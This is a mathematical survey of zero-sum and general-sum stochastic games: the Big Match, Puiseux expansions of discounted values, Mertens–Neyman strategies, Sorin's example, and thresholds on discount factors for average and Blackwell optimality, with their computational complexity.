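Player 1 gains nothing by letting the stopping probability depend on the round number. If player 1 is sure to stop eventually, player 2 plays Right throughout and the average payoff is 0. Otherwise, for any small δ there is a round after which player 1 stops with probability less than δ. Player 2 plays Right up to that round and Left from then on. Player 1 then gets 0 by stopping up to that round and an average of 0 by never stopping. Only stopping later gives more, and its probability is less than δ, so the average payoff is below δ.

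Blackwell and Ferguson made the stopping probability depend on what player 2 has done. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a version of the strategy with a short proof. Player 1 keeps a count $b$, which starts at some whole number $N$, rises by one whenever player 2 plays Right and falls by one whenever player 2 plays Left. In each round player 1 stops with probability

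$$\frac{1}{(b+1)^2}.$$

If player 2 mostly plays Right, player 1 gets good payoffs and stops less and less often. Playing mostly Left keeps player 1's payoffs low but risks player 1 stopping at a payoff of 1. If the count falls to zero, player 1 stops for certain.

To see how much this guarantees, credit player 1 with 1/2 for each round as long as play continues, and with the actual payoff of 1 or 0 from the moment of stopping. Let $G(b)=\frac{b}{2(b+1)}$, which is slightly less than 1/2 for large $b$. If player 2 plays Left, player 1 gets 1 for ever with probability $1/(b+1)^2$ and otherwise goes on with count $b-1$. If player 2 plays Right, player 1 gets 0 with the same probability and otherwise goes on with count $b+1$. The stopping probability is exactly the one that balances the two cases:

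$$\frac{1}{(b+1)^2}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{(b+1)^2}\Big)G(b-1)=G(b)=\Big(1-\frac{1}{(b+1)^2}\Big)G(b+1).$$

Induction on the number of rounds shows that the expected credit in any round is at least $G(N)$, whatever sequence of Left and Right player 2 chooses. Player 2 cannot do better by reacting to player 1's moves, since player 1 continues in every round before the end.

The credits are close to the true payoffs. Until player 1 stops, the count never falls below zero, so player 2 has played Left at most $N$ times more than Right. The true payoffs before stopping therefore total at most $N/2$ less than the credits. Over any $T$ rounds player 1's expected average is at least

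$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}-\frac{N}{2T}.$$

With $N=49$, this is 0.49 minus a term that shrinks to 0.005 after 4,900 rounds. If player 2 always plays Right, the probability that player 1 ever stops is $1/(N+1)$, or 2 per cent, because the stopping probabilities fall so fast that their sum is small. If player 2 always plays Left, player 1 stops within 50 rounds and earns 1 from then on.

The strategy is closely related to the discounted ones. Player 1's discounted optimal stopping probability equals $1/(b+1)^2$ when the effective horizon is $b(b+2)$ rounds. With $N=49$, player 1 therefore starts as if the horizon were 2,499 rounds. The horizon becomes 3,599 rounds after ten more Rights than Lefts, and 1,599 after ten more Lefts than Rights. Adjusting γ to past play works, although no fixed γ does. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, near-optimal play for the long-run average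 must use the past in the Big Match, and *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* states that in general such play needs infinite memory.

### Fractional powers of 1−γ

Since the Big Match has no error in its value, it gives no idea of how slowly a discounted value can approach the average one. Bewley and Kohlberg (1976), in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, answered the general question for finite two-player zero-sum games. For every state $s$ and every γ close enough to one,

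$$v_\gamma(s)=c_0(s)+c_1(s)(1-\gamma)^{1/K}+c_2(s)(1-\gamma)^{2/K}+\dots,$$

where $K$ is a positive whole number that depends on the game. This is a Puiseux series, a power series in a fractional power of the variable. The discounted value therefore converges to $c_0(s)$, and the error is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/K}$. Optimal strategies have a similar expansion.

The proof is algebraic. Finitely many polynomial inequalities express that a pair of stationary strategies is optimal at γ and that a vector is the value. Tarski's principle for real closed fields eliminates the strategies, leaving finitely many polynomial conditions on γ and the value alone. A bounded function that satisfies such conditions has a Puiseux series near the end point.

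Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that, as $n$ grows, the average value of the $n$-round game converges to the same limit as the discounted value. Renault proves this by comparing the $n$-round game with the discounted game whose effective horizon is $n$. The limit can therefore be found from $n$-round games instead of discounted ones, but the $n$-round values need not have a fractional power series. Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which the $n$-round value behaves like $(\ln n)/n$.

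Fractional powers already occur in a game with one non-absorbing state, which Renault uses as an example. In each round both players choose whether to wait or to act. If both wait, player 1 receives 0 and play goes on. If exactly one of them acts, player 1 receives 1 in every round from then on, and if both act in the same round, player 1 receives 0 for ever. The value equation is

$$v=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix}\gamma v&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{2-\gamma v}.$$

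The second step follows because player 1 makes player 2 indifferent by waiting with probability $1/(2-\gamma v)$. Rearranging gives the quadratic equation $\gamma v^2-2v+1=0$, and its root between 0 and 1 is

$$v_\gamma=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{\gamma}=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}.$$

The limit is 1, and the error shrinks only as the square root of $1-\gamma$.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Discounted value | Error |
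|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

In the wait-or-act game, making the effective horizon ten times longer reduces the error by a factor of only about three. An error of ε requires an effective horizon of $(1/\varepsilon-1)^2$ rounds, which is 9,801 rounds for an error of 0.01. When both players restrain in the Good–Bad game, the same tenfold increase, from $\gamma=0.99$ to $\gamma=0.999$, reduces the error for a start in Good from 0.046 to 0.005. Other games can require discount factors far closer to one than the wait-or-act game does.

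The square root comes from player 1's trade-off between two losses. Suppose player 1 acts with a small probability $y$ in each round. If player 2 also acts, player 1 ends up with 0 with probability $y$. If player 2 always waits, player 1 is certain to get 1, but only after about $1/y$ rounds, and this delay reduces the discounted payoff by about $(1-\gamma)/y$. The two losses are equal when $y=\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Under the average criterion the delay doesn't reduce the payoff, so player 1 can guarantee $1-y$ for any positive $y$, however small. But if $y=0$, player 2 can wait for ever and player 1 earns 0.

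In the wait-or-act game, the discounted optimal strategy is a reasonable one for the average-reward game. Player 1 acts with probability $1-v_\gamma$, which guarantees an average of exactly $v_\gamma$. This discounted value converges slowly to the average value of 1, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it is 0.909. The error in the value does not predict the loss from using the strategy, since in the Big Match the discounted value equals the average value but player 1's discounted optimal strategy is useless in the average-reward game.

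Vrieze gives a condition that rules out fractional powers below the first. If both players have optimal stationary strategies in the average-reward game, then $c_1=\dots=c_{K-1}=0$, and the error in the discounted value is of order $1-\gamma$. To see why, let player 1 commit to an average-optimal stationary strategy. Player 2 then faces an MDP where, as in games of perfect information, one pure stationary strategy is optimal for all γ close to one. Its discounted payoff is a ratio of polynomials in γ. The least that player 1 can receive therefore differs from its limit by at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, and that limit is at least the average value. This gives

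$$v_\gamma\ge v^*-C(1-\gamma)$$

for some constant $C$, where $v^*$ is the average value. The same argument with the players' roles exchanged gives an upper bound.

The theorem does not apply to the wait-or-act game because player 1 has no optimal strategy there, only strategies whose payoffs come as close to 1 as desired. The theorem's converse is false. In the Big Match the error in the value is zero, and so of order $1-\gamma$, but player 1 has no optimal or even nearly optimal stationary strategy. The value can therefore converge fast even when no good stationary strategy exists. The constant $C$ depends on the game, and the proof does not give its size.

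### A discount factor that moves during play

Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem identifies a limit of discounted values, but does not by itself imply that a player can secure this limit without discounting. Kohlberg proved in 1974 that players can do so in absorbing games, which have only one non-absorbing state. Mertens and Neyman published a full proof of the general result in 1981 and announced it in *Stochastic games have a value* (1982). In every finite two-player zero-sum game, and for every positive ε, each player has a strategy that secures the limit to within ε, both in the long-run average and in the average over any sufficiently large finite number of rounds. The number of rounds needed does not depend on the opponent's strategy. Monash had independently reached a weaker version in 1979, in which the number does depend on that strategy.

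The strategy generalises the count in the Big Match. In Renault's presentation the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and player 1 keeps a score $d_t$ that determines a discount factor $\gamma_t$. A higher score means a $\gamma_t$ closer to one. In round $t$ player 1 plays an optimal strategy of the $\gamma_t$-discounted game, receives $r_t$, sees the next state $s_{t+1}$ and updates the score:

$$d_{t+1}=\max\{\,d_1,\;d_t+r_t-v_{\gamma_t}(s_{t+1})+4\varepsilon\,\}.$$

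Player 1 becomes more patient after payoffs above the value of the next state and less patient after payoffs below it. Mertens and Neyman's own version keeps the discount factor fixed within each block of rounds and changes it between blocks.

Why should this protect the long-run average? Because player 1 plays optimally for $\gamma_t$, the value equation gives, in expectation,

$$(1-\gamma_t)\,r_t+\gamma_t\,v_{\gamma_t}(s_{t+1})\ge v_{\gamma_t}(s_t),$$

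which rearranges to

$$v_{\gamma_t}(s_{t+1})-v_{\gamma_t}(s_t)\ge-(1-\gamma_t)\big(r_t-v_{\gamma_t}(s_{t+1})\big).$$

Player 2 can lead play to a worse state only by giving player 1 a surplus, and the expected fall in value is at most $1-\gamma_t$ times that surplus. At a fixed $\gamma$ the falls can add up until no value is left, as they do when player 2 always plays Right in the Big Match. With the moving discount factor, each surplus raises the score, which brings $\gamma_t$ closer to one and makes the next fall smaller. Player 1 chooses $\gamma$ as a function of the score so that the integral of $1-\gamma$ from $d_1$ onwards is less than ε. The total expected fall is then less than ε, however many surpluses player 2 gives.

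Changing the discount factor also changes the values player 1 uses to measure the states. Bewley and Kohlberg's series bounds the rate of this change tightly enough that player 1 can choose a link that keeps the effect of each adjustment below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma_t)$. The extra $4\varepsilon$ in the score more than covers these losses. Renault takes the current discounted value minus the area remaining under the curve, and shows that the expectation of this quantity rises in each round by at least $2\varepsilon$ times the expected value of $1-\gamma_t$.

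This quantity is bounded, so the expected sum of all the $1-\gamma_t$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. The expected number of rounds in which the score is at its lowest level $d_1$ is therefore at most $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma_1))$. In all other rounds, by the update rule, the payoff equals the value of the next state plus the rise in the score, minus $4\varepsilon$. Summing these equations over many rounds gives an expected average payoff within $8\varepsilon$ of the limiting value.

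The theorem holds without any assumption about recurrent sets or mixing. But solving the discounted game at a single γ does not give player 1 a good strategy, because player 1 needs optimal strategies for a range of discount factors and a record of past payoffs to choose among them.

Such a strategy is also nearly optimal in the discounted game for every γ close enough to one, so player 1 need not know the exact discount factor. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, shows that this robustness does not extend to every translation-invariant charge, a way to weight infinitely many rounds under which shifting the whole stream of payoffs by one round does not change the overall payoff. Neyman constructs such a charge under which player 2 can answer any strategy of player 1 in the Big Match with one that brings the payoff as close to 0 as desired. Player 2 cannot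 guarantee less than 1/2 without knowing player 1's strategy, so the game has no value under this charge. In a finite MDP, by contrast, a stationary strategy that is optimal for all γ near one remains optimal under every translation-invariant charge.

### Sorin's example with general payoffs

In games that are not zero-sum, a limit of discounted equilibrium payoffs may not be an equilibrium payoff of the undiscounted game. *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* (Sorin, 1986) shows this with a variation on the Big Match in which player 1's payoffs are unchanged but player 2's are no longer their negatives. Mertens had shown that the sets of discounted equilibrium payoffs have at least one limit point as γ tends to one. Sorin's example refuted the natural conjecture that such a point is an equilibrium payoff of the undiscounted game. If true, the conjecture would also have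 proved that undiscounted equilibria exist.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | (1, 0) for ever | (0, 2) for ever |
| Continue | (0, 1), and play goes on | (1, 0), and play goes on |

Player 1 can guarantee 1/2. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by playing Left with probability 2/3 in every round. At every discount factor, every equilibrium gives the players exactly these amounts, including equilibria in which they react to past play.

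The proof looks at the best equilibrium for each player. Sorin first shows that both players must randomise in its opening round. Let $u$ be the highest discounted equilibrium payoff of player 1, and let $t$ be the probability of Left in the opening round of an equilibrium that attains it. Stopping gives player 1 exactly $t$, so $u=t$. Continuing must give the same, and what follows is again an equilibrium, worth at most $u$ to player 1. Hence

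$$u\le(1-\gamma)(1-t)+\gamma u .$$

This simplifies to $u\le1-t=1-u$, so $u$ is at most 1/2. For player 2, let $w$ be the highest equilibrium payoff and $s$ the probability that player 1 stops in the opening round. Left and Right must both give $w$, so

$$w\le(1-s)(1-\gamma+\gamma w),\qquad w\le2s+(1-s)\gamma w .$$

Two thirds of the first inequality plus one third of the second gives

$$w\le\tfrac23 s+(1-s)\big[\tfrac23(1-\gamma)+\gamma w\big].$$

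If $w$ were greater than 2/3, the right-hand side would be an average of numbers below $w$, which is impossible. The only equilibrium payoff pair is therefore (1/2, 2/3). The factor $1-\gamma$ cancels in both bounds.

In the undiscounted game the equilibrium payoffs are the pairs

$$(a,\;2(1-a)),\qquad \tfrac12\le a\le\tfrac23 .$$

A payoff is an undiscounted equilibrium payoff here if, for every positive ε, the players can approximate it with strategies that form an ε-equilibrium in all sufficiently long games. These payoffs form a line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). At every point on the segment, neither player gets less than in the discounted game, where the equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 2/3), and at least one gets at least 1/9 more.

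No other payoffs are possible because player 1 must eventually stop with near certainty. While play continues, the two payoffs in each round add up to 1. The players can guarantee amounts that add up to 7/6, so if play were likely to go on forever, at least one of them would do better by deviating. After a stop, the payoffs lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 2), and only those on the segment give each player at least the guaranteed amount.

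To reach a point on the segment, player 2 plays Left with probability $a$ in every round. Player 1 uses a strategy like Blackwell and Ferguson's, which rarely stops if player 2 plays Left less often than agreed and is more likely to stop if player 2 plays it more often. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, because stopping yields $a$ and continuing for ever yields only $1-a$. If player 2 plays Left too often, player 1 is likely to stop at a Left, which gives player 2 nothing. If player 2 plays Left too rarely, play continues and player 2 averages at most $a$, which is no more than $2(1-a)$ because $a$ is at most 2/3.

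Sorin's discounted equilibrium is stationary. In each round, player 1 stops with probability $(1-\gamma)/(3-\gamma)$ and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Player 2's expected payoff is 1/2 per round before the stop and 1 per round from the stop onwards. The rounds before the stop carry two thirds of the discounted weight, so player 2's discounted payoff is 2/3 at every γ. The long-run average depends only on the payoffs after the stop, so the same strategies have average payoffs of (1/2, 1). This point lies on Sorin's segment, but the strategies are not an average-reward equilibrium, because player 2 could raise the average from 1 to 2 by always playing Right. In the limit as γ tends to 1, player 1 never stops and the average payoffs are (1/2, 1/2). Player 2 could then raise the average to 1 by always playing Left.

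Replacing the discounted game with a long finite one does not help, since Sorin proves that (1/2, 2/3) is also the only equilibrium payoff for every finite number of rounds. A stricter definition of equilibrium would not help either, because it could only remove payoffs from a set that has one member. The discounted payoffs converge in this game, but to the wrong limit, so convergence does not show that a limit is right. In other games the discounted payoffs do not converge, and Renault and Ziliotto show in *Limit Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games* (2020) that small changes in the game's payoffs need not restore convergence.

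### Undiscounted equilibria for two players and for more

Sorin's example left open whether every game with general payoffs has undiscounted equilibria. Thuijsman and Vrieze proved in 1989 that two-player games with a single non-absorbing state have them. According to *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor* (Simon, 2011), their proof still starts from a sequence of stationary discounted equilibria with γ tending to one, and it constructs different kinds of ε-equilibrium depending on how the sequence behaves. The limit of the sequence need not itself be an undiscounted ε-equilibrium, but one can be constructed from it.

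Vieille extended the result in 2000 to all finite two-player games. *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* reduces the problem to a narrower class, in which payoffs are zero outside absorbing states, one player's payoffs in those states are all positive, and that player can force play to reach one of them. A companion paper shows that all games in this class have ε-equilibria for every positive ε. The result requires no condition on mixing or recurrent sets, but the equilibrium strategies may depend on history.

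Simon's alternative proof for the narrower class uses a separate discount factor for each state. Ordinary discounting applies to all the time that passes after a decision, but Simon's applies only when play returns to the state where the decision was made, so a move that leaves the state for good is not discounted. This removes one source of error in the ordinary discounted game, where time spent in other states distorts a choice between two moves that both leave the current one. Simon saw no way to extend the proof to three players.

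The general question remains open for three or more players. Solan proved in 1999 that three-player absorbing games have undiscounted equilibrium payoffs. According to *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025), this result has not yet been extended to games with more than one non-absorbing state. A correlated equilibrium is a weaker kind of solution, in which a device outside the game sends the players private signals on which they can base their actions. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) credits Solan and Vieille with proving in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has such an equilibrium without discounting, provided that the device can send signals throughout play.

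## How close to one without a mixing assumption, 1996–2026

Computer scientists looked for the missing threshold in terms of the size of a game's description. Suppose a zero-sum game has $n$ states, integer payoffs of size at most $W$, and transition probabilities that are whole multiples of $1/D$. They wanted a γ, computed from $n$, $W$ and $D$ alone, that is close enough to one for every such game. This γ determines the running time, because standard methods for discounted games need a number of iterations roughly proportional to the effective horizon, as Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz point out in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025).

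A discount factor can be close enough to one in an approximate or an exact sense. In the approximate sense, the discounted value is within ε of the average value. In the exact sense, the discounted solution gives the average value without error, or gives strategies that are exactly optimal for the average reward. In some games, the exact sense requires a horizon billions of times longer than the approximate one.

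### Deterministic games played in turns

The easiest case is a game of perfect information without chance moves. A pair of pure stationary strategies then leads play along a path into a cycle, and the average reward $g$ is the mean payoff on the cycle. Let $S_t$ be the sum of $r_u-g$ over rounds 0 to $t$. Each complete trip round the cycle adds zero to this sum, so at most $n-1$ terms remain, each of size at most $2W$. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

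$$v_\gamma-g=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tS_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |v_\gamma-g|\le 2(n-1)W(1-\gamma).$$

The bound holds for every pair of pure strategies, and the discounted and average-reward games both have optimal pure strategies, so it also holds for the value. An effective horizon of $2(n-1)W/\varepsilon$ rounds therefore brings the discounted value within $\varepsilon$ of the average value.

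The exact requirement uses the fact that cycle means cannot be arbitrarily close together. Each is a fraction with denominator at most $n$, so two different ones are at least $1/(n(n-1))$ apart. Let player 1 use a pure discounted optimal strategy. Against any pure stationary reply, its discounted payoff is at least the discounted value. Passing from discounted to average quantities costs the error bound twice, once for the payoff and once for the value, so the average payoff is at least $v^*-4(n-1)W(1-\gamma)$, where $v^*$ is the average value. If the loss is smaller than the gap between cycle means, there is no loss at all. The strategy is therefore exactly average-optimal whenever

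$$\frac1{1-\gamma}>4n(n-1)^2W .$$

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives Zwick and Paterson's 1996 bound as $8n^3W$. The constant 8 is therefore large enough, but at least twice as large as necessary. The paper proves that, with four or more states, it is enough for $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to exceed $\frac23(n^3-n)W$, about a twelfth of the 1996 bound.

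The cubic growth occurs even with one player. Consider a game with $n=40$ states and payoffs of size at most $W=10$. From the start, one route passes through ten states with payoff 10 each and ends in a cycle of ten states. The other passes through ten states with payoff −10 each and ends in a cycle of nine. Each cycle gives a payoff of 1 once per trip and 0 otherwise. The second route has the better average, 1/9 against 1/10, but collects 200 less before reaching its cycle. A player who discounts takes it only if the effective horizon exceeds about $200\times90=18{,}000$ rounds. If the lengths of the paths and cycles grow in proportion to $n$, this threshold grows as $n^3W$. The first route's average is only 1/90 lower, so a player who accepts an approximate optimum could use a much shorter horizon.

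The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial because its horizon is proportional to $W$, so its running time depends on the size of the payoffs and not just on their number of digits. But if the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, meeting the approximate requirement takes only about $2n/\varepsilon$ rounds, which is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. *Stochastic Mean Payoff Games* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2011) credits Roth and colleagues with reaching the same kind of guarantee by rounding the payoffs and solving the rounded game.

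### Adding chance moves

With chance moves, average rewards can be much closer together. In 2009 Andersson and Miltersen found a sufficient γ by examining when the order of the discounted payoffs of two pure stationary pairs can change. These payoffs are ratios of polynomials in γ, so multiplying their difference by the denominators gives a polynomial in $x=1-\gamma$ with integer coefficients. The order can change only at a root of this polynomial.

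An old bound of Cauchy's shows that none of those roots lies between 0 and $1/(2H)$ if no coefficient of the polynomial exceeds $H$ in size. The lowest nonzero coefficient is at least 1 in size. For $x$ in this range, the later terms divided by the lowest power of $x$ add up to at most $Hx/(1-x)<1$ in size, so they cannot cancel the lowest term. Once $1-\gamma$ is below $1/(2H)$, the order of any two pairs stays the same as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a discounted optimal pair is also average-optimal.

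According to Allamigeon and colleagues, Andersson and Miltersen's coefficients can be as large as $2W(n!)^2\,4^nD^{2n^2}$. The resulting horizon is enormous, but the number of digits in γ is polynomial in the size of the game. A computer can therefore write down the discounted game in polynomial time, so any method that solved discounted games in polynomial time, with γ given by its digits, would do the same for average-reward games. The iterative methods are not polynomial in this sense, because their running time grows with the horizon, not the number of digits.

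Boros, Elbassioni, Gurvich and Makino showed in *On discounted approximations of undiscounted stochastic games and Markov decision processes* (2013) that no better argument can avoid the enormous horizon for exact optimality. Even with one player, one random state, and payoffs and probabilities of polynomial size, exact optimality can require γ to be exponentially close to one. In their game, which has a number of states proportional to $n$ and payoffs up to order $n^{20}$, $1-\gamma$ has to be of order $n^{1/12}/2^{n/3}$ or smaller.

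A simpler game shows how a single random state can have this effect. The player chooses either to receive 1 now and 0 in every later round, or to receive 0 now and enter a lottery. The lottery leads to one of eight absorbing states, two for each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7.

| Prime | First state: probability | Payoff per round | Second state: probability | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
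| 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/6 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 3 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/28 | 4 | 3/14 | 0 |

The average payoff of the lottery is

$$\frac14\Big(-\frac12-\frac23+\frac35+\frac47\Big)=\frac1{840}.$$

The lottery has a positive average payoff, so it is the only average-optimal choice. Under discounting it is worth $\gamma/840$, against $1-\gamma$ for the immediate payoff, so the player prefers it only when the effective horizon exceeds 841 rounds. The four fractions almost cancel, leaving $1/(4\times2\times3\times5\times7)=1/840$. The Chinese remainder theorem gives payoffs that almost cancel in the same way for any list of primes. With the first ten primes, the game has 22 states, payoffs of at most 28 and probabilities with denominators of at most 290, and the player prefers the lottery only when the horizon exceeds 64 billion rounds. Each further prime adds two states and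 multiplies the required horizon by more than the prime itself.

The approximate requirement is easy to meet in the lottery game. Its discounted value is always within $1-\gamma$ of its average value, so a horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of 100 rounds suffices for an error of 0.01. A player who wrongly takes the immediate payoff loses less than one part in 64 billion per round. The difficulty also depends on the lottery leading to separate recurrent sets. For irreducible games of perfect information with a fixed number of random states, the 2013 paper gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm that uses discounting.

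### When even a rough value needs a long horizon

With many random states, the approximate requirement can be just as demanding. Allamigeon and colleagues use a one-player game that works like climbing a staircase. At the bottom, the player can either rest and receive 0 or attempt the first step and receive −1. The player has no choice on later steps. Every step succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends the player back to the bottom. A player who reaches the top receives 1 per turn forever.

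With 21 states, the player needs 20 successes in a row. Someone who keeps trying is certain to reach the top, so the average value is 1. Under discounting, a single attempt is worthwhile only if

$$2^{-20}\,\frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}>1,$$

which requires an effective horizon of about 1.05 million rounds. Up to that point the best discounted strategy is to rest, and the discounted value is 0. The error is therefore 1, half the range of payoffs in the game. Past that point the value rises slowly. On average, the player spends about 2.1 million rounds below the top and pays for about 1.05 million attempts, so an error of 0.01 needs roughly 315 million rounds.

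If each step succeeds with probability $1/D$ and an attempt costs $2W-1$, the player starts climbing only at a horizon of about $(2W-1)D^{n-1}$. A bound on γ therefore has to involve the denominator $D$. Even with two states and fixed payoffs, the horizon grows without limit as $D$ increases. The slow version of the Good–Bad game depended on its transition probabilities in the same way.

If a horizon polynomial in $n$, $W$ and $D$ were enough for all turn-based games, it would give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for games with any number of random states. Boros and colleagues note in their 2011 paper that such an algorithm would imply a polynomial one, whose existence was a long-standing open question.

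### Blackwell thresholds

Andersson and Miltersen's argument proves that its strategies are average-optimal and also remain discounted optimal at every larger γ, a property called Blackwell optimality. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, for every γ above it, all discounted optimal strategies are Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced it for MDPs as the "Blackwell discount factor" in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). The classical definition requires only that some strategy be optimal for all γ near one. That does not help someone who solves the game at one γ, because the solver may return a different strategy that is optimal only at that γ.

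For the average reward, Blackwell optimality can be more than anyone needs. Take three states in a cycle that pays −9, 19 and −10 in turn, and let the player choose in the first state between going round and staying put for 0. Both choices average 0, so any discounted optimal choice is average-optimal at every γ. But one trip round the cycle has the discounted payoff

$$-9+19\gamma-10\gamma^2=(1-\gamma)(10\gamma-9),$$

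which is negative below $\gamma=0.9$ and positive above it. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 0.9.

Allamigeon and colleagues generalise this construction to a longer cycle whose payoffs are the coefficients of a polynomial with a root very close to one. For deterministic games with fixed $W$, the logarithm of the horizon at the Blackwell threshold can be of order $(n\log n)^{1/3}$ and is never more than order $\sqrt n\log n$. This horizon can therefore grow faster than any power of $n$, whereas a horizon of order $n^3W$ is always enough for average-optimality.

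For turn-based games with chance moves, the best known bound says that discounted optimal strategies are Blackwell optimal, and hence average-optimal, as soon as

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>4WD^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

The improvement over the 2009 result comes from comparing fewer pairs of strategies. If a pure stationary strategy is not optimal in a discounted MDP, the player can improve it by changing the action in a single state, so it is enough to compare strategies that differ in one state. The polynomials for these comparisons have lower degree and much smaller coefficients. Fixing one player's strategy reduces a two-player game to such an MDP.

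The staircase shows that the factor $D^{n-1}$ is unavoidable, but the binomial factor may not be needed. For the 21-state staircase, the general bound gives about 3 trillion rounds, while the true threshold is 1.05 million.

The bound for average-optimality alone has a smaller binomial coefficient when few recurrent sets can be reached. Gaubert and colleagues could handle chance moves under this criterion only in unichain games. The 2026 paper drops that condition. Its bound for unichain games is $4WD^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{3}$, which is still exponential in the number of states, so a single recurrent set does not by itself give a short horizon.

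Some of the 2025 bounds relied on a theorem by Dubickas about algebraic numbers close to one, but the theorem's published statement omits a necessary condition. The same three authors and Allamigeon later corrected these bounds. The corrected bounds are still among the best for deterministic games, but with chance moves they are always weaker than the bound above.

### Simultaneous moves

The Big Match shows that when both players move at once, no γ can guarantee good average-reward strategies in every game. General bounds can apply only to the value, and even approximating the value may require a γ doubly exponentially close to one, with $1-\gamma$ as small as $2^{-2^k}$ in a game whose size is proportional to $k$.

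The wait-or-act game, where the error is about $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, extends naturally to $k$ levels. If exactly one player acts, play moves up a level, and from level $k$ it moves to a goal that pays player 1 a payoff of 1 for ever. If both act, player 1 gets 0 for ever. If both wait, play returns to level 1. All payoffs before the end are 0. Let $u_i$ be the discounted value at level $i$, with $u_{k+1}=1$ for the goal. The value equation is

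$$u_i=\gamma\,\frac{u_{i+1}^2}{2u_{i+1}-u_1}.$$

Subtracting $u_1$ from the fraction gives

$$\frac{u_{i+1}^2}{2u_{i+1}-u_1}-u_1=\frac{(u_{i+1}-u_1)^2}{2u_{i+1}-u_1}.$$

When $u_1$ is close to 1, the denominator on the right is close to 1 as well, so the advantage of a level over level 1 is about the square of the advantage one level higher. The goal's advantage is $e=1-u_1$, which is the error in the discounted value, since the average value is 1. At level $k$ the advantage is about $e^2$, one level below it is about $e^4$, and by level 1 it has shrunk to about $e^{2^k}$. There it has to balance the loss from one round of discounting, which is about $1-\gamma$. Hence

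$$e\approx(1-\gamma)^{1/2^k}.$$

Each extra level replaces the error with its square root. An error of 0.01 requires an effective horizon of about $10^{64}$ rounds with five levels, in a game with only seven states, and about $10^{2048}$ rounds with ten levels.

A discount factor doubly exponentially close to one is also always enough. *A Potential Reduction Algorithm for Two-person Zero-sum Mean Payoff Stochastic Games* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2011 result of Hansen and colleagues that $1-\gamma=\varepsilon^{\eta N^{O(n^2)}}$ suffices to approximate the value within ε, where $N$ is the largest number of actions in a state and $\eta$ measures the bit length of the payoffs and probabilities. Miltersen showed in a 2011 manuscript that this bound is almost tight.

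Oliu-Barton gave a sharper version in 2021. Asadi and Chatterjee use it in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* with $\gamma=1-2^{-2^B}$, where $B$ is polynomial in the size of the input. For payoffs between 0 and 1, at most $m$ actions per player, payoffs and probabilities that are multiples of $1/D$, and an error of at most $2^{-b}$, it is enough that

$$2^B\ge n\,m^n\Big[4\big(\lceil\log_2n\rceil+n\lceil\log_2m\rceil+\lceil\log_2D\rceil+3\big)+b\Big].$$

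For the seven-state game and an error of 1/128, this gives $B=16$, so $1-\gamma=2^{-65536}$. The game itself needs only about $2^{-224}$.

### Computing with such a discount factor

The discount factor $1-2^{-2^B}$ has $2^B$ binary digits, too many to store even for moderate $B$. Asadi and Chatterjee instead represent numbers as sums of a few positive or negative powers of two and write only the exponents in binary, so the discount factor has two terms, $1$ and $-2^{-2^B}$. A computer can add, multiply and compare such numbers exactly in polynomial time. Exact arithmetic can take exponential time in ordinary floating-point notation, which writes a number as a whole number times a power of two. For example, $2^{-1}$ and $2^{-2^n}$ are both short in this notation, but their difference has $2^n-1$ significant digits.

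With this notation, one can check a proposed value without solving the game. The proposal consists of a stationary strategy for each player and, for each strategy, lower and upper bounds on the value of every state when the opponent replies optimally. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 faces an MDP. Let $\Psi$ be its one-round map. If a proposed lower bound $L$ satisfies $L\le\Psi(L)$ in every state, applying $\Psi$ repeatedly never lowers it and converges to the MDP's value, so $L$ is a lower bound. Checking the inequality takes one application of $\Psi$. The same argument works for upper bounds with the inequality reversed. The game's value lies between what player 1's strategy guarantees and what player 2's strategy concedes, so it is known accurately when these are close.

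The hard part was proving that suitable short bounds always exist. Rounding each state's value separately can violate the condition $L\le\Psi(L)$. Suppose state X gives reward 0 and leads to state Y, which gives reward 1/3 forever. Their values are $\gamma/3$ and $1/3$, which agree in almost all of their first $2^B$ binary digits. Rounding makes them equal, but the condition requires the bound for X to be at most $\gamma$ times the bound for Y.

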